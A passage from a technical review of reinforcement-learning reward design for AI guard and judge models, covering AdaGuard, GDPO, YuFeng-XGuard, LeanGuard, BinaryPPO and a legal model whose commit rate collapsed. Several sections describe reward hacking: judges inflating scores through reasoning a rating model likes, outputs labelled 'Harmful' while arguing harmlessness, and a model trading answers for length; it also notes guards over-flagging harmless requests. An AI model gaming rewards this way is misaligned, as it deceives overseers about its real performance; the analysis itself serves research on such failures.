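| D | −1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1.58 | −0.25 |

With the ordinary method, B has a positive advantage even though half its verdicts are wrong. The format reward has 12 times the variance of the correctness reward in this group, and D's penalty lowers the average total so much that B is above it. Training would make B's two wrong verdicts more likely. GDPO puts the three rewards on the same scale, and B's advantage becomes negative.

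GDPO gives C the lowest advantage, even though C has fewer wrong verdicts than B. Misjudging the difficulty of one rule now counts as much as adding 600 characters of commentary. Giving every reward equal influence is only right if the developer cares about them equally.

Weights can correct this because GDPO applies them after normalizing. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with one formatting error, ordinary GRPO cancelled the format weight. With GDPO, a weight of 0.1 would shrink the faulty rollout's advantage from −2.65 to −0.26 before the batch step. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports the same cancellation of weights in practice, in agents whose training collapsed at every weight across a tenfold range.

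### Evidence for and against separate normalization

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with GDPO and five times with summed rewards. GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for summed rewards, and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 76.3%.

They also tried summing the rewards and skipping the division by the standard deviation, as RSafe's developers did. Accuracy was 29.3%, and no output had the correct format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which is probably why the model never learned the format. Skipping the division is therefore risky when one reward has a much wider range than another and no gate links them.

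Even with GDPO, reward weights may not produce the priorities a developer wants. In mathematics training with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones, Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers ran too long. The model learned the easier reward first. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

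Other researchers have had mixed results. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model kept its peak accuracy when the rewards were normalized separately, but peaked early and then drifted down when they were simply combined. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models to write code, and found GDPO within 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO at three model sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the fourth. Their method keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor, replacing the rewards' covariances with their correlations. In the example above, this would rescale all four advantages without changing any signs, so B's would still be positive. Its average score was still higher than GDPO's at every size, so the overall strength of each group's update seems to matter too.

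Verma got the worst results when he tried his own version of separate normalization on a search agent with five rewards. None of the four runs beat his gated sum, though one was unstable and another ran out of memory, which weakens the evidence. He explains that separate normalization suits rewards that vary independently, while his rose and fell together. AdaGuard's rewards also overlap, since output that the program can't parse scores −1.5 on all three, and GDPO then penalizes the same mistake three times.

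Normalizing each reward separately can also magnify trivial differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's updates become noisier as the spread of rewards within a group shrinks. Suppose 15 of AdaGuard's 16 rollouts have perfect format and the other adds 30 stray characters, which lowers its format reward to 0.79. That rollout's format advantage is −3.87, the same as if its output were unreadable.

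Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't compare GDPO with an ordinary sum in their ablations, so the case for using it in AdaGuard rests on the arithmetic and on results from other tasks.

### Did the reasoning help?

To discourage needless reasoning, AdaGuard's training checks whether the reasoning changed the verdict. Whenever the judge labels a rule "High" and reasons about it, the program samples a second verdict on the same text and rule with reasoning turned off. The score for that rule depends on both verdicts.

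| With reasoning | Without reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1 if the rule is hard, +0.8 if easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

Under these scores, reasoning is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy enough. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on an easy rule without reasoning. Skipping the reasoning earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. If the two verdicts are independent, reasoning earns more only if it raises accuracy above about 89%. At 50% accuracy without reasoning, the threshold is about 58%. The judge should therefore reason only on rules where it is unsure or where reasoning helps a great deal.

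Earlier reward schemes came from work on mathematics and don't transfer directly to judging. *Learning When to Think* (2025) starts with rewards of +2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one without reasoning, and +1 and 0 with reasoning. A judge that is right more than two-thirds of the time without reasoning would therefore earn more by skipping it, however accurate its reasoning is, and most two-label judges easily exceed that accuracy. The paper adds a correction across the batch to prevent this one-sided behaviour. *When2Think* (2026) instead gives correct answers a bonus that shrinks as the reasoning gets longer, and shrinks faster on questions that a reference model usually gets right.

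AdaGuard also has a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, rate the reasoning, and the rating multiplies the score, so a right verdict can earn between 0.5 and 1.5 times its usual score. The rating depends partly on whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, so an output like RSafe's on Superman's address, where the reasoning contradicted the verdict, should lose part of its reward. A high rating can't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or increase the score for unnecessary reasoning. Otherwise, unnecessary reasoning could earn up to 1.5 on a rule where skipping it earns 1.

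The rating still affects how much reasoning must improve accuracy to be worthwhile. In the example with 80% accuracy, top-rated reasoning only has to raise accuracy to about 83%, because correcting a wrong verdict then earns 2.25. A judge can therefore increase its reward by learning to write reasoning that the rating model rates highly.

The comparison is noisy because it relies on one extra sample. The two verdicts are also sampled at different temperatures, 0.9 for the rollouts and 0.3 for the extra verdict according to the paper's hyperparameter list, although *AdaGuard* describes the settings as matched. A lower temperature makes sampling less random, so the judge gives its preferred verdict more consistently at 0.3. On rules the judge usually gets right, the comparison therefore overstates how reliable the judge would be without reasoning during training.

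At the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict on about 23% of the rules the Gemma model reasoned about and made a correct one wrong on 17%, a net gain of six points. For the second model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-4B, the figures were 20% and 18%, a net gain of two points. Verdicts changed on roughly 40% of these rules in each model, and some of the changes must be chance differences between samples.

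### One advantage for six verdicts

GDPO separates the rewards but still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout gets five rules right and one wrong while the other rollouts average four right, training makes the wrong verdict more likely along with the five right ones.

This error averages out over many rollouts. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that with large groups, GRPO's shared advantage gives each token the right credit on average. A wrong verdict appears more often in rollouts that score badly, so it becomes less likely over time. But if six verdicts vary independently and by the same amount, each gets on average only 1/√6, or 41%, of the advantage it would get alone, and the other five add noise. Learning each verdict as well as it would be alone takes about six times as many rollouts. Training on all six rules in one prompt therefore needs about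 as many rollouts as giving each rule a separate prompt.

Uninformative groups are rarer when each rollout contains several verdicts. If a judge is 95% accurate on every input, all eight rollouts in a group are entirely right 66% of the time with one verdict per rollout and 9% of the time with six.

A more precise method would give each verdict its own advantage. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) divides the output into blocks and trains each block only on its own reward. The experiments used mathematics answers followed by a statement of confidence. The second block needs a different baseline, because a confidence of 90% should score well after a right answer and badly after a wrong one. The method therefore compares each confidence statement only with others that follow the same outcome. It performed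 about as well as a carefully designed single reward.

AdaGuard's output would suit this approach, since the judge is prompted to treat each rule independently and the program already scores each verdict. The opening description of the text is harder to assign to a single verdict because it affects all of them. *SD-GRPO* (2026) handles similar links between the parts of a figure caption by averaging each part's advantage with that of the whole output.

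Feng, Ding and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology and Fudan University address a related imbalance in a different guard model also called *AdaGuard*. This model reads the recorded actions of a software agent, writes one analysis and lists every rule the agent broke. The reward gives partial credit when the list overlaps with the reference list. The training update gives the analysis a fixed one-third of the total weight and the list two-thirds, so a long analysis can't outweigh a short list.

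### Small differences in accuracy, larger ones in speed

Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested the Gemma version of Capital One's AdaGuard on seven public safety datasets and on 12,291 texts with unfamiliar rules. The table gives average macro-F1. The second column is recalculated without SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse.

| Mode | All tasks | Without SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
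| Never reason | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| Always reason | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Decide for each rule | 90.3 | 89.2 |

The three modes score within about one point of each other, and removing a single dataset changes which one comes first. J1's average moved by 1.4 points after a change to the reward that should have had no effect, so none of these gaps is convincing. The YuFeng-XGuard experiments test more directly whether guard models need to reason at all.

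The savings are clearer. In the automatic mode, where the judge decides for each rule whether to reason, it used 669 tokens and 7.45 seconds on average, compared with 1,069 tokens and 11.55 seconds when it always reasoned. Never reasoning takes the least compute because the judge writes only the verdicts, and its average F1 is only about a point below the best mode's. Even 7.45 seconds is a long wait for a filter that has to run before a chatbot can answer. Across all tasks, the automatic mode matched Gemma-4-26B, a general model that takes up much more memory, and came within 0.2 points of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard model.

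On hard rules, reasoning raised the trained Nemotron model's F1 from 21.8 to 44.9, and the automatic mode reached 44.8. The modes scored about the same on easy rules, so the averages understate how much reasoning helped on hard ones.

The next table follows both models through training, in automatic mode on the unfamiliar rules. F1 here counts each rule's verdict separately.

| Stage | Gemma F1 | Gemma: rules reasoned about | Nemotron F1 | Nemotron: rules reasoned about |
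|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.8 | 21.9% | 26.8 | 56.2% |
| After SFT | 76.5 | 0.4% | 46.3 | 0% |
| After GRPO | 80.1 | 31.8% | 64.5 | 36.3% |

Supervised training almost eliminated reasoning in this mode, and GRPO restored it. Forcing the supervised Gemma model to reason raised its F1 on hard rules by 7 to 9 points without any reinforcement learning, so part of GRPO's lead over supervised training must come from reasoning more often.

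Removing parts of the reward shows that the comparison with a second verdict keeps the reasoning selective. Without it, the Gemma model reasoned about nearly every rule by step 60, as the gap in the decision reward would predict, and its F1 was about 80 with or without the quality rating. With the comparison but no quality rating, the model reasoned about 25% of rules and scored 78.1. With both, it reasoned about 37% and scored 80.0. The full reward thus matched the F1 of constant reasoning with about a third as much reasoning.

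Language models generated the unfamiliar rules and their labels with the same process that produced the training data. One person checked 82 of the generated explanations and agreed with the automatic evaluator in 93% of cases about whether the verdict was correct. Performance on rules that a company's own staff wrote could be quite different.

Anyone reusing the method has to choose more than 30 numbers, from the bonus for correcting a verdict to the number of stray characters allowed. The experiments remove whole parts of the reward but don't vary these values. Some depend on the task. For example, leaving out the last verdict reduces the format reward to 0.63 on a list of ten rules and to −0.68 on a list of two. Normalization makes the exact size of some penalties less important. The comparison with a verdict given without reasoning is the part most worth copying, but a developer would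 need to reset its scores if the judge had a different accuracy or if delays mattered more or less.

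## YuFeng-XGuard: reinforcement compared with supervised training

Capital One's AdaGuard scored about the same with reasoning as without it, which leaves open whether a guard model needs to reason before giving a label, and whether it needs reinforcement learning at all. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba tested both. They trained a guard model on supervised examples, added GRPO and measured the difference, then released a model trained without GRPO.

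### A guard model that answers first

YuFeng-XGuard dates from January 2026 and comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Its prompt lists 28 kinds of risk, from hacker attacks to unqualified legal advice, each with a short code. The model's first token is its verdict, either one of these codes or the code for "safe". An explanation follows, so it can't change the verdict. An operator who only needs to block or allow a message can stop generation after the first token and use that token's probability as a confidence score.

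The full training set has 2.8 million examples in 25 languages. Large models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote the labels and explanations, and a stronger model checked them. In about 10% of the data, the new label contradicted the one in the source dataset, and Lin and colleagues often dropped these examples. RSafe, by comparison, learned from about 10,000 labels without explanations.

For the GRPO experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2 million of these examples and then ran GRPO on the same data. The reward has three parts:

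| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Safe" or "unsafe" matches the reference | +0.5 |
| The risk category matches the reference | +0.5 |
| The output breaks the required format | −0.2 |

If a user asks for help with money laundering, the verdict "economic crimes" earns 1, "property infringement" earns 0.5 and "safe" earns 0. For a safe text, if "safe" counts as a category, the verdict "safe" earns 1 and any other earns 0. This gives the judge a slight incentive to answer "safe" when in doubt. If it names the right category for 70% of the unsafe texts it flags, flagging an unsafe text earns 0.85 on average, so flagging is the better choice only when the judge is at least 54% sure the text is unsafe. The span reward in RL4HS had a much stronger bias, with a threshold of 71% in the earlier example.

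### Results in both output orders

Lin and colleagues tested each model with the label first and with the explanation first. The figures are F1 in percent.

| Test | SFT, label first | SFT, explanation first | GRPO, label first | GRPO, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 78.54 | 78.39 | 79.75 | 79.84 |
| Replies | 80.63 | 78.34 | 80.58 | 80.89 |
| Multilingual messages | 76.25 | 74.19 | 76.46 | 79.34 |
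| Multilingual replies | 78.51 | 76.42 | 78.21 | 78.55 |
| Attacks, messages | 93.66 | 92.47 | 93.79 | 94.09 |
| Attacks, replies | 83.79 | 82.10 | 83.86 | 83.55 |
| Safe completion, messages | 89.32 | 88.58 | 89.91 | 90.53 |
| Safe completion, replies | 53.87 | 53.17 | 54.93 | 54.76 |
| Average | 79.3 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 80.2 |

Before GRPO, the model scored lower on every test when it explained its judgment before giving the label than when it gave the label first. GRPO raised the explanation-first average by 2.2 points, with the largest gain on multilingual messages, from 74.19 to 79.34. It raised the label-first average by only 0.4 points, and label-first scores on ordinary and multilingual replies fell slightly.

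After GRPO, explaining first scores half a point higher on average than answering first. Without multilingual messages, the difference falls to 0.2 points. Reasoning may help most with those messages because the model can work out what they mean before judging them.

Part of the explanation-first gain may come from practice with that order. Lin and colleagues describe supervised training only with the label first, so explaining first was probably unfamiliar to the supervised model. They didn't fine-tune a model to explain first, which would have been the fairest comparison with GRPO, or give the supervised model extra training to match the GRPO stage.

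YuFeng-XGuard uses supervised training alone because it is simpler and because explaining before the verdict makes users wait. The choice looks sensible for a filter that needs an answer after one token. The released 8-billion-parameter model averages 82.8 on ten sets of user messages, compared with 79.4 for PolyGuard, the best guard model from another developer. Without two of those sets, PolyGuard leads by 87.2 to 86.7. One of the two is S-Eval, whose data was also a main source of YuFeng-XGuard's training examples, and the other tests whether guard models flag harmless requests.

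### Why GRPO adds little when the label comes first

A short calculation explains the small label-first gain. Suppose a judge has two labels and gives the correct one with probability p. Supervised training and GRPO both push p upwards, and they differ only in how hard they push on each example. Measured on the log-odds of the correct label, the average push in a large group is

- 1 − p for supervised training
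- p(1 − p) for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation
- √(p(1 − p)) for standard GRPO

| Probability of the correct label | Supervised | GRPO, no division | Standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Supervised training updates the judge most on examples it gets confidently wrong, while GRPO updates it most on examples where it is unsure. If the judge gives the correct label 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, and the judge learns nothing from them. Skipping these examples helps if the reference label is wrong but hurts if the judge is wrong. GRPO also has to estimate by sampling what supervised training calculates exactly.

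GRPO can help more when the model writes its explanation before the label, because it can reinforce any explanation that leads to the right label, while supervised training only teaches the model to imitate the teacher's explanations.

### Other comparisons of GRPO with supervised training

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on explanations from DeepSeek-R1, then tried GRPO with various group sizes, learning rates and sampling temperatures. Every GRPO model scored below its fine-tuned counterpart, even though the models reasoned before giving a verdict. The best one, which started from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and was trained further on difficult cases, lost 1.1% in average F1. GRPO models tended to miss harmful texts, so the team also tried separate penalties for misses and false alarms. A second round of supervised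 training with extra copies of the difficult examples raised F1 by about 0.5%.

GRPO had little room to improve the model on the training data. When Sreedhar and colleagues sampled four judgments per example, all four were correct for 85% of examples. They also suspect that explanations from a teacher as strong as DeepSeek-R1 are hard to improve on.

GRPO did better in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which presents a guard model for text, images, video and audio. The paper reports that the GRPO versions of its model beat the supervised versions at detecting both harmful messages and harmful replies. Rewarding concise correct answers also cut the output to about 177 tokens, which rewarding accuracy alone did not do.

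In GSPR, Li and colleagues found larger gains from GRPO in naming the broken rule than in deciding whether a text was safe. Accuracy at naming the rule rose from 68.4% after the cold start to 78.3% after GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 69.8% to 77.9% on Qwen3-8B. Their supervised stage was small, so these results mostly show that GRPO is useful when a developer has many labels and few written explanations.

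Supervised training can also make a guard model too cautious. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that heavy fine-tuning led its model to flag more harmless requests. In the GRPO stage that followed, another language model compared the whole output, both label and explanation, with the reference. With a simpler reward for sharing keywords with the reference, the model could write "Harmful", argue that the request was harmless and still score well.

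### The case for reasoning first

Whether a guard model should reason is a separate question from how to train it. Sreedhar and colleagues used only supervised training, and compared models that give just a label with models that reason first. The models had the same starting point and the same labelled examples. One model learned to do both, with half its examples in each mode. The table gives average F1 in percent on standard safety tests and on tests with rules the model had not trained on.

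| Training and use | Standard tests | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Both modes, used without reasoning | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Both modes, used with reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

The average gain on standard tests is under a point, but scores on some of the harder sets rose much more. F1 rose from 72.4 to 79.3 on OpenAI Moderation and from 87.9 to 93.8 on the replies in XSTest. It fell from 81.2 to 77.0 on replies in the Aegis test set.

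The model trained in both modes scored as well on standard tests without reasoning as with it. Learning to explain a label may therefore improve a judge even if it never writes explanations once deployed. However, a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, scored lower without reasoning (81.6) than with it (83.0) after the same mixed training.

Reasoning is more clearly useful when the rules change. On CoSA, a test that includes a game company that allows slurs and a film producer that allows graphic descriptions, full reasoning raised F1 from 81.8 to 88.2. But on Gemma-3-4B, the gain across all the tests with new rules was only 0.3 points. Full reasoning also made each judgment take 171% longer, compared with 35% for a single sentence.

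Supervised training can also teach a model to apply new rules without reasoning. Lin and colleagues added rules for an online shop to the prompt and tested YuFeng-XGuard on them. The ordinary Qwen3-8B model scored an F1 of 0.49 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.91 without reasoning, after training on many examples in which a language model had invented or altered the rules.

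### LeanGuard and the case against

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) argues that reasoning adds nothing to accuracy on standard safety tests. The paper's guard model, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and writes no text. It reads the whole input in one pass and labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

The central experiment uses GuardReasoner's training data, which includes written reasoning. Na trained one version of the model to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to write only the labels, with otherwise identical data and training schedules. The figures are average F1 over the three labelling tasks, from three training runs.

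| Starting model | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base, 220 million parameters | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | – | 82.90 |

On Llama, the reasoning made no measurable difference. On T5, an older kind of model, it lowered F1 by 7 points, but Na treats this as weaker evidence because T5 may have trouble producing a verdict after a long text. The released GuardReasoner models scored 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. LeanGuard matched them using about a hundredth of the computation.

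The encoder also gives a small check on the earlier calculation. Na trained it with generalized cross-entropy, which gives less weight than the ordinary supervised loss to examples the model gets badly wrong. Its weighting falls between those of supervised training and GRPO without the division. It didn't help here, as F1 was 81.83, about a point below the ordinary supervised loss.

### Is the verdict settled before the reasoning?

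Na explains the result by arguing that the reasoning guard's verdict is already determined before it generates any text. The first piece of evidence is that resampling the guard's reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs.

For the second, Na trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. Na trained it to recognize verdicts of "harmful" from the state just before the verdict, then applied it to earlier states. Its average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 at both the start and the end of the reasoning.

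Neither result proves that the reasoning has no effect. Resampling measures how consistent the reasoning is, but a model may reach the same verdict every time and still need the reasoning to get there. Measuring its influence would require comparing each verdict with the one the same model gives when it can't reason. When Capital One's team did this for AdaGuard, about 40% of verdicts changed, though some of the changes were due to chance and the comparison covered only rules the model had chosen to reason about. A flat average from the probe could also hide scores that rose for some texts and fell for others.

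In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that confidence did change during reasoning. They interrupted the reasoning after every token and read the probability of each label. In one example, a safe message started with a 9% chance of the label "unsafe" and ended at 99%. Across the safe texts that models ended up flagging, the average probability also rose steadily. Some of this rise is due to selection, since a text had to end with a high probability to count as a false alarm. But the verdicts in cases like the 9% example were clearly not settled at the start.

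Na's experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning. The reasoning models in the controlled comparison were trained only with supervised learning. GuardReasoner added DPO, but none of the reasoning guards was trained on fresh rollouts with GRPO or a similar method. Na limits the claim to models trained this way and expects reasoning to help more with rules that combine several conditions or require looking something up.

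The YuFeng-XGuard results suggest that the omission matters only a little. With supervised training alone, explaining first lowered the score by 1.4 points, which agrees with Na's view that imitated reasoning doesn't help. After GRPO, explaining first raised the score by half a point. Reinforcement learning seems able to make the reasoning useful, but current safety tests leave little room for improvement.

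### Reasoning and false alarms

Average F1 can fail to show a practical disadvantage of reasoning. A company that screens millions of messages may tolerate false alarms on only 1% of safe ones. It can meet this limit by raising the guard model's probability threshold for flagging a message, but this works only if the model assigns lower probabilities to its incorrect verdicts than to its correct ones.

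Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes almost every probability close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. A threshold high enough to exclude the false alarms therefore also excludes many correct flags. At a 1% false-positive rate, their fine-tuned Llama model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning but only 13.8% with it. At the usual threshold, however, reasoning improved accuracy by up to 11.1% in their fine-tuned models. Na found a similar gap at the 1% rate, where LeanGuard caught 44.8% and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

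Averaging the probabilities a model gives with and without reasoning can recover much of the loss. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, was tested on spotting unsupported answers to questions about COVID-19 research. At the 1% rate, it caught 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped here because the model raised few false alarms to begin with. Running both modes takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone, so averaging suits a second check better than a filter on every message.

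### BinaryPPO's very large gains

A model that answers only yes or no has no reasoning for reinforcement learning to improve, so the earlier calculation predicts little benefit over supervised training. *BinaryPPO* (Pandey and Jin, 2026) reports the opposite, with gains of 40 to 60 percentage points. Pandey and Jin trained two small models on eight datasets using a variant of PPO, GRPO's predecessor. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy in percent on four of the datasets. BinaryPPO and supervised training each made ten passes over the data.

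| Training | Film reviews | Fact checking | OpenAI Moderation | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 50.3 | 38.0 | 50.5 |
| SFT | 55.2 | 49.9 | 40.1 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary PPO | 51.1 | 40.0 | 97.5 | 84.5 |
| BinaryPPO | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The supervised results are hard to believe. Ordinary classifiers have for years exceeded 90% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, yet ten passes over the data improved this model by 0.2 points. The most likely explanation is a fault in the supervised training or the scoring. Ordinary PPO produced most of the improvement on the two safety sets, so BinaryPPO's own changes account for only a small part of the gain on OpenAI Moderation.

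BinaryPPO also combines reinforcement with supervised training. Its loss includes a supervised term for the correct label, along with an entropy term meant to keep the model from becoming too certain too early. Pandey and Jin don't report a version without the supervised term, so the results don't separate its effect from that of the reward.

The published reward is

reward = κ × s × log p

Here p is the probability the model gave its answer, s is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, and κ sets the scale. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so with κ at 1 and s at +1 or −1, a right answer given with 90% probability gets a reward of −0.11 and a wrong one with the same probability gets +0.11. Maximizing this reward would train the model to give wrong answers. Reversing the sign would favor right answers, but one given with 50% probability would then get 0.69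 and one with 99% only 0.01, although the reward is supposed to encourage confidence.

The loss also has a sign error. The algorithm is supposed to minimize the loss, but minimizing the supervised term as printed lowers the probability of the correct label. The code that produced the results presumably differs from the formulas.

The results of one experiment may also point to a problem in the code. Without the entropy term, accuracy on film reviews fell to 7.7% for Qwen and 4.8% for Gemma, while random guessing would score 50%. If all the answers were readable, both models had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones but were giving the opposite label.

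The high scores also fail to carry over to other data. Pandey and Jin trained models on either OpenAI Moderation or JailbreakBench and tested them on the other, where accuracy was between 53.5% and 62.3%. On JailbreakBench's 200 examples, 53.5% is only seven more correct answers than random guessing would average, though they describe the results as well above chance. On a rebuilt version of a causal reasoning test, Qwen scored exactly 50%, but Gemma scored 87.5%.

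Memorization could explain part of this drop. Pandey and Jin say they generally used the standard training and test splits, but they don't describe a held-out portion for JailbreakBench or for the 1,680 examples in OpenAI Moderation. If the models saw the test examples during training, the 98% score mostly measures memorization.

BinaryPPO shows that a mixture of PPO, supervised loss and an entropy term can fit small models closely to a set of yes/no labels. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats supervised training, because the supervised models it beat had barely learned the task.

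## A yes/no model that stopped answering: refusal to commit to a label

BinaryPPO's models could output only yes or no. A model that writes text before its answer can also finish without giving one, and a badly designed reward can make this the usual outcome. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) describe an extreme case in *Better Call Reward*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. The share of questions it answered, called its commit rate, fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

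This model answers legal questions and doesn't judge another model's output. But like a guard model, it has to end with one of two labels, so a judge could fail in the same way. The legal model usually gives no verdict, whereas the empty lists that RL4HS's reward encouraged were verdicts that a program could score.

### A reward that ignored the answer

The questions came from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. One task asks whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, for example, and another asks about the terms of consumer contracts. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

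reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

The formula measures each quantity in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, up to three. The result doesn't depend on whether the model gives the right answer, or any answer at all. Sahoo and Shenk chose the formula deliberately, as an example of rewarding a model for looking like a lawyer.

One test question was about a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract valid if a court strikes out one part. The correct answer was yes. Before training, the model's whole output was "Answer: Yes". Afterwards it wrote 203 words explaining what severability means and never answered.

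| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Commit rate | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when committed | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Accuracy overall | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Words per output | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per output | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per output | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The first three rows are linked:

accuracy overall = commit rate × accuracy when committed

After training, the model committed to a label on 10.9% of the questions and was right on 65.7% of those, so its overall accuracy was 7.2%. The lower commit rate accounts for the entire drop in overall accuracy. If the model had still answered 90% of the questions with the same 65.7% accuracy, its overall accuracy would have risen to 59%.

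### Deliberate evasion or a cut-off answer?

In the abstract on the ICML website, Sahoo and Shenk call the collapse strategic and say the model learned that long non-answers score higher than short correct ones. Their full text from October 2026 is more cautious. Training and testing both limited outputs to 256 tokens. The average output grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and reached 256 at the end. The answer comes last, so the limit may have cut it off. Testing the same model with a higher limit would settle the question, but Sahoo and Shenk leave this to future work.

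Leaving out the answer barely increases the reward. Under the published settings, one standard deviation of length is about 67 words, so replacing the two-word answer with two more words of explanation adds only about 0.009 to the reward, while growing from 108 to 193 words adds 0.38. The reward mainly favoured length, and the missing answers look more like a side effect.

Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never answering is optimal under this reward, assuming the model can write equally long and citation-filled text with or without an answer. Under that assumption, always answering is also optimal. Refusing does strictly better only if responses that include an answer tend to be shorter, or if the token limit leaves no room for both the long text and the answer.

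The changes in accuracy when committed are not good evidence that the model adopted a strategy, such as keeping its ability and answering selectively. The rise from 55.6% to 65.7% rests on about 35 answers, of which 23 were right, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%. Two of the 16 tasks supplied 18 of those answers. If the model had kept its earlier accuracy on each task, it would have got 20 or 21 of the 35 right, so the improvement amounts to two or three answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy when committed fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the trained model answered only five of them.

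### When refusing pays

Rewarding correct labels encourages a judge to answer. Suppose its best guess is right with probability p. Under the usual accuracy reward, a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong or missing verdict scores 0. Guessing therefore scores p on average, which is better than refusing whenever p is above 0.

Refusal can pay once wrong verdicts cost something. Let a wrong verdict earn −L and an answer of "unsure" earn c. Committing earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than c only if

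p > (c + L) / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong verdict (L) | Reward for "unsure" (c) | Commit only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 0 | 91% |
| 20 | 0 | 95% |

A developer can accidentally give a model an incentive to withhold its verdict. Capital One's team did this with AdaGuard's correctness reward, which scores a missing verdict above a wrong one.

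The effect of a penalty also depends on the number of labels. With two labels, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so "unsure" is never the better choice when the threshold is 50% or lower. A penalty of 1 with no reward for "unsure" should therefore have no effect on a judge that picks the more likely label. The same penalty matters a great deal for a puzzle with dozens of possible answers, where a guess is usually wrong.

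The two kinds of error can also have different penalties. Suppose a guard model earns 1 point for a correct label and 0.2 for "unsure", but loses 4 points for missing an unsafe reply and 1 point for a false alarm. Its expected score is highest if it answers "unsafe" when the probability that the reply is unsafe is above 60%, "safe" when it is below 16%, and "unsure" in between. The operator can then send the "unsure" cases to a human reviewer.

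### Why refusal persists

Once a judge refuses almost every time, GRPO gets little training signal. If 1% of rollouts commit to a verdict, only 8% of groups of eight contain one, and the other 92% provide no signal. Under the plain accuracy reward, a wrong verdict earns the same 0 as a refusal, so a group provides signal only if it contains a correct verdict. If half the verdicts are correct, only 4% of groups do.

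Groups of 64 would raise the share containing a verdict from 8% to 47%, but would require eight times as many samples. Sahoo and Shenk's model had a higher commit rate, 10.9%. At that rate, about 60% of groups of eight would contain a verdict, so training with a better reward could probably still have rescued it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can override the threshold the developer intended. In a group with seven refusals and one verdict, the verdict's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the values of L and c, because the division cancels the size of the difference in reward. In such groups, training makes verdicts more likely whenever they are right more than half the time, even if the developer chose L = 20 to set a threshold of 95%. Without the division, the intended threshold applies, and a judge whose accuracy is below it keeps refusing.

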